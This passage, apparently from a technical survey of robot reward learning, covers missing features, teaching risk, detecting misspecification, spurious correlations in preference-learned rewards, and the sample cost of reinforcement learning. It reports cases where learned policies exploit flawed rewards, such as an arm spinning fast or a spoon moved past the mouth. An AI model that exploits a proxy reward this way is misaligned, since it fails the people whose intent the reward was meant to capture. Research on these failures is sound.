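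Each time she picks the higher path, the odds of +1 rise by a factor of about 2.7, and each time she picks the lower one they fall by the same factor. If she picks the higher path in seven of ten answers, the robot becomes 98% sure that she likes height, and with fourteen of twenty it becomes 99.97% sure. She actually dislikes height, and on a desk without a laptop the robot will lift the cup for no reason. Keeping a full belief over the weights doesn't prevent this, because Bayes' rule only compares the candidates on the robot's list with each other and can't show that all of them are wrong.

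How much a missing feature can cost depends on how much the person cares about it. Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, measure this with a quantity they call teaching risk. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of features, with weights w* scaled to length 1, and that the learner observes only Aφ(s), where the matrix A may drop some features or mix them. The teaching risk is

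ρ = the largest value of w*·v over all v with Av = 0 and ‖v‖ ≤ 1

Here v is a change in the features that the learner can't observe, and ρ is the most that such a change can matter. If the learner lacks some features, ρ is the length of the part of w* for those features. The coffee weights −1, 4 and −2 have a length of about 4.6, so leaving out distance gives a risk of 4/4.6 = 0.87. Leaving out tilt gives 0.44, and leaving out height gives 0.22.

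The learner in this setting imitates the teacher by matching the totals of the features it observes. Haug and colleagues prove that

difference in true return < ε/σ + ρ × D

where ε is the remaining mismatch in the observed totals and D is the largest distance between the full feature totals of any two policies. The factor σ accounts for how A rescales the features, and equals 1 if A only drops some of them. More demonstrations can bring ε close to zero, but they change neither ρ nor D.

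A row of five cells illustrates the second term. From left to right, the cells have rewards of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and the learner can observe only whether it is in the middle cell. The best policy goes right and then alternates between the last two cells, for an average of 0.75 per step. A learner that goes left and alternates between the first two cells visits the middle just as often, so it matches the demonstrations perfectly, however many there are, but averages −0.75. The teacher can improve this worst case by performing less well. If she alternates between the middle cell and its right-hand neighbour, the worst matching policy alternates between the middle cell and its left-hand neighbour, which averages −0.25 instead of −0.75.

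The bound gives the worst-case loss, and the typical loss is smaller. In grid-world experiments with randomly chosen matrices A, learners often did well despite a fairly high teaching risk. This happened more often when distant rewards counted almost as much as immediate ones, because a learner then only has to reach a good location eventually.

### Noticing that a feature is missing

A missing feature does show up in the data. Haug and colleagues also prove, under a technical condition on the set of possible policies, that the teacher's best behaviour looks suboptimal under every reward the learner can express whenever the teaching risk is above zero. But when the risk is small, some weights make that behaviour look nearly optimal, so the effect of a missing feature is easy to mistake for slight carelessness by the teacher.

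Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, developed a way to detect human input that no weights explain. Their method infers the rationality coefficient β, which most methods fix in advance, together with the weights. It keeps the weights at length 1 because scaling them up would have the same effect as raising β. If the person is teaching something on the feature list, some set of weights explains her input with a high β. Otherwise, her input looks nearly random under all weights, and the robot's belief concentrates on the lowest values of β. The robot can then stop and ask what she meant, or ignore the input. At β = 0 it ignores the input automatically, because every motion is equally probable under all weights and its belief about them doesn't change.

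Twelve people guided a seven-jointed robot arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot had features for efficiency, height above the table and distance from the laptop. When people tried to protect the laptop, ten of the twelve demonstrations were each enough to give the robot high confidence in the right weights. The robot had low confidence in all weights when people tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which no feature described.

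The test failed when the missing feature was correlated with a known one. From a different starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, and the robot concluded with high confidence that the laptop was what mattered. Demonstrations from people who took a short path close to the laptop correctly gave low confidence. With all twelve demonstrations combined, confidence fell below the level in the real laptop task, though the laptop remained the slightly favored explanation. More input helped because people had solved the task in different ways, whereas twelve copies of the same misleading path would have raised the robot's confidence in the wrong explanation.

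A low β can also come from a known feature that people find hard to demonstrate. The robot's table feature added up the cup's height above the table at every step, so the ideal motion was to lower the cup to the table immediately and then slide it along, but most people lowered it gradually. A single demonstration was ambiguous, but all twelve together were enough to identify the correct weights.

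For corrections, Bobu and colleagues estimate β by comparing the push with the smallest sufficient one, as FERL does, and scale the usual update by the probability that the known features explain the push. In a second study, 12 people corrected the arm in four tasks, and in two of them the robot lacked the relevant feature. In those two tasks, the method had significantly lower regret than one that learned fully from every push (p = 0.001). When the robot had the feature, the difference was not significant. Participants also reported less unintended learning. Without the feature, the robot still didn't learn what participants wanted, but it avoided changing weights that were already right.

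This kind of test works best on short feature lists. A more flexible model can fit nearly any single push or demonstration, so it may take much more human input to reveal that the model can't fit all of it, as Bobu and colleagues point out. A network therefore has fewer gaps than a short list, but its gaps are harder to detect.

Approximation error need not be permanent, because a designer can revise her list of features. Once she knows that distance from the laptop is missing, she can write that feature, compute it for the stored trajectories and refit the weights to the old answers. In the height example, the old answers would then support a preference for height less strongly. They still would not be enough to separate a preference about height from one about distance, because every pair had the same feature differences. She would need a few new comparisons in which height and distance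 vary separately.

Finding out which feature to add is harder. A low β indicates that the listed features can't explain an input, but not what the person had in mind. Haug and colleagues propose an algorithm that repeatedly adds whichever available feature lowers the teaching risk most. In grid worlds, it did consistently better than adding random features. But the teacher must know the true weights and exactly what the learner observes, and a user at home knows neither in that form. With feature traces, the user can supply a feature by moving the arm, if she can tell what is bothering her.

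Designers can also miss features without anyone noticing, as Katz and colleagues' driving study suggests, since adding a learned feature improved the results. Design work reduces approximation error, and this is a good reply when the missing features are few and show up in testing, but a weaker one when a missing feature first matters on a desk that nobody tested.

### Accurate rewards that produce bad policies

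A network that learns a reward from raw states avoids many missing features, but it can base the reward on the wrong ones. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studied this problem in three simulated tasks: moving a two-jointed arm to a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. An error-free program compared trajectories from an expert policy that took random actions between 0% and 100% of the time. The researchers trained a reward network on these comparisons, then trained a policy on the learned reward for a million steps.

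| Task | Comparisons | Accuracy on unseen comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 780 | 94% | 4% | 83% |
| Reaching | 7,140 | 96% | 5% | 83% |
| Reaching | 52,326 | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 780 | 89% | 6% | 99% |
| Feeding | 7,140 | 96% | 44% | 99% |
| Feeding | 52,326 | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 780 | 87% | 0% | 97% |
| Scratching | 7,140 | 92% | 0.3% | 97% |
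| Scratching | 52,326 | 93% | 1.3% | 97% |

The learned rewards caused these failures, since they rated these policies above the ones trained on the true reward. With the most data, the learned reward for the reaching task gave its own policy a score of 45.0 and the much better policy trained on the true reward 3.4. Its own policy folded the arm up and spun it fast. Speed was weakly correlated with reward in the training data, and the spinning arm moved faster than in any training trajectory. Similarly, nearly all the feeding trajectories approached the mouth from the front, so the network learned to reward moving the spoon towards the back of the head, even after it had passed the mouth.

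More data raised the success rate in feeding from 6% to 60% but made almost no difference in scratching. In reaching, the success rate rose a little, but the average true return fell from −13.3 with 780 comparisons to −42.7 with 52,326. A simulated running robot was an exception, as its learned reward came to rate the better policy correctly with more comparisons. This was probably because the true reward depended almost entirely on forward speed, which the network received as an input.

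The data varied less than these totals suggest. Tien and colleagues compared every pair within each fixed set of trajectories, so 40, 120 and 324 trajectories produced 780, 7,140 and 52,326 comparisons. The largest dataset had 67 times as many comparisons as the smallest but only about 8 times as many trajectories. Since the program made no errors, its 52,326 answers amounted to one ranking of 324 trajectories, which carries at most about 2,240 bits, or 0.04 bits per answer.

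### Distractors, noise and hidden information

Some of the network's inputs had no effect on the true reward. In the reaching task, these distractors included joint angles and speeds, while the reward depended only on the distance to the target and the effort of the motors. Performance improved drastically when Tien and colleagues removed the distractors, and fell almost linearly as they put more of them back. A designer who writes a feature list also removes distractors, because she leaves out whatever she thinks is irrelevant. But removing distractors did not improve performance in the feeding task, where the network incorrectly handled an input that does affect the reward, the position of the spoon relative to the mouth.

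Mistakes in the answers made the problem worse, and ordinary tests didn't reveal it. Rewards trained on answers from noisy simulated teachers remained highly accurate on unseen comparisons, but their policies did far worse. Adding more of these noisy comparisons appeared to reduce performance further, although the share of wrong labels stayed just under 3%. For the feeding task, Tien and colleagues measured the EPIC distance between learned rewards and the true reward. On the training data, a reward trained on noisy answers was closer to the true reward than one trained on perfect answers (0.136 against 0.165). On the states that the policies reached, it was farther away (0.164 against 0.130).

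One experiment tested the effect of hidden information by removing the reward network's inputs about the food. The robot then spilled the spoon's contents on the way to the mouth and succeeded in 4% of attempts, against 97% when the network had those inputs. That 97% is well above the 60% in the main feeding experiment, so the two sets of runs are not directly comparable. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, so the policy could do the task without information that the reward network needed.

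In the scratching task, performance rose sharply when the network received one extra hand-specified feature, which indicated whether a scratch had just happened. The true reward counts a scratch only if the tool touches the right spot, has moved far enough since the last contact and doesn't press too hard. Without the extra feature, the network had all the measurements for this rule but didn't learn it, even with more data, more parameters and no distractors.

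### More answers and more varied answers

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) uses six small grid tasks designed to produce misleading correlations. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples while the agent moves and becomes calm when the agent stops. Good trajectories go straight to the goal and stop there, so calm water correlates with success. A network may then learn to reward calm water, which the agent can get by standing still anywhere.

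The methods used 300 simulated answers for the four easier tasks and 600 for the others. Whether a run succeeded depended mostly on which explanation the network had learned. In a test with 25 runs, ordinary preference learning failed in 6 and IMPEC, Chen and colleagues' method, failed in 2. IMPEC picks the trajectory whose place in a ranking would be most informative for the network, finds that place through a few comparisons, and derives further labels from the ranking. For example, if the new trajectory beats one that beats ten others, IMPEC labels it as better than those ten without further comparisons. The evidence that IMPEC has an advantage is fairly weak (p = 0.082 in this test, and between 0.01 and 0.37 across the six tasks), and the simulated teachers made few mistakes, which helps a method that derives labels from earlier answers. Choosing pairs by information gain without the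 ranking was no better than choosing them at random.

Ordinary preference learning also improved with more random comparisons. It still failed in some runs with 900, but with 1,500 its results were about as steady as IMPEC's with 300. The amount of data matters less than whether it includes exceptions to the misleading pattern, so this improvement need not conflict with the results for reaching and scratching. Suppose judging by calm water and judging by reaching the goal give different answers in one comparison out of ten. Then about 30 of 300 comparisons can separate the two explanations, and about 150 of 1,500. If the answers never differ, more comparisons will not help. The spinning arm is closer to this last case, because none of the training trajectories spun as fast as the final policy.

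Comparing the policy's own behaviour should supply the missing exceptions, but it doesn't always fix the reward. Christiano and colleagues' agents did much better when people answered questions throughout training. Tien and colleagues ran 50 rounds in which they added ten trajectories from the latest policy, compared them with each other and with the old ones, and briefly continued training both the reward and the policy. Performance remained poor. They describe the test as preliminary, and continuing from a network that had already learned the wrong reward may have been part of the problem, since Hejna and Sadigh got better results when they restarted from the same initial parameters after every session.

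Misleading correlations can also fool a learner that uses hand-specified features, as with the robot that confused a person's body with a laptop. But a short list of features gives the learner fewer wrong explanations to choose from, and a designer can look at the weights and notice an odd one. None of these experiments measured the size of that advantage by testing both kinds of features on the same task.

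### Good features can leave policy learning expensive

Even with a perfect reward function, a robot still has to learn how to earn the reward. Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) prove in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* that this can take many attempts even with good features. In their example, an agent moves down a tree with H levels, going left or right at each step, and only one of the 2^(H−1) end points gives a reward of 1. With 20 levels there are 524,288 end points, and the agent has to try a large share of them to find the reward reliably.

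Surprisingly, an agent can need exponentially many trajectories even with features that look useful. Du and colleagues give each state a list of d numbers, with the lists for any two states almost perpendicular. A weighted sum of these numbers can approximate the expected return of every policy from every state, with an error of roughly √(H/d), where H is the number of levels. For 20 levels and 2,000 features, that is about 0.1, ignoring a constant factor. These small errors across the wrong branches are enough to hide the one right branch, even if the agent knows where every action leads. In another version, the features represent the best policy exactly and with a clear margin, and the search still takes exponentially long.

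These are worst cases, and their features describe returns, transitions or policies, not rewards. Earlier work shows that polynomially many trajectories are enough if the features represent the best achievable returns exactly and nothing is random. The same is true if the agent can watch an expert and the best policy is linear in the features, so demonstrations can reduce the need for environment steps as well as comparisons.

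In the tree, the agent discovers a reward only by reaching it, whereas a robot can compute a learned reward for a state it has not visited. If the robot can also predict where its actions lead, it can plan without trying every path. But the agents in PEBBLE and in Christiano and colleagues' work learn by trial and error, so when a correct reward is zero almost everywhere, the states where it is not zero can be as hard for them to find as the end point of the tree.

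In Tien and colleagues' experiments with a running robot, a reward learned from 52,326 comparisons correctly rated a policy trained on the true reward above the policy trained on the learned reward. The policy trained on the learned reward earned a true return of only 1,237, against 3,447 for the other. Since the learned reward already ranked the two policies correctly, more labels could have done little to close this gap, but more training or better settings for the reinforcement learning might have.

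### What each cost depends on

In the table, "more data" means more human input on the same task, and "more tasks" means that the effort is spread over several tasks or users. The last column covers features that a robot learns from other data before it learns the reward.

| Cost | Hand-specified features | End-to-end network | Features learned first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design time | Falls with more tasks that use the same features | Falls with more tasks that use the same inputs and settings | Falls with more tasks that use the same features |
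| Labels per task | Not at all, but low from the start | Not at all if each network starts from scratch | Falls with more tasks, counting the earlier labels |
| Labels per user | Not at all, but low from the start | Not at all if each user has a separate network | Falls with more users who care about the same things |
| Missing features | Not at all, until someone adds the feature | Falls with more data if the raw state contains the information, otherwise not at all | Not at all while the features stay frozen |
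| Spurious correlations | Falls with more varied data; a short list leaves fewer of them | Falls with more varied data; more of the same helps only if it includes exceptions | Falls with more varied data, including the earlier data |
| Environment steps | Not with more labels; falls with more tasks if they can reuse trajectories | Not with more labels; falls with more tasks if they can reuse trajectories | Not with more labels; falls with more tasks if they can reuse trajectories |
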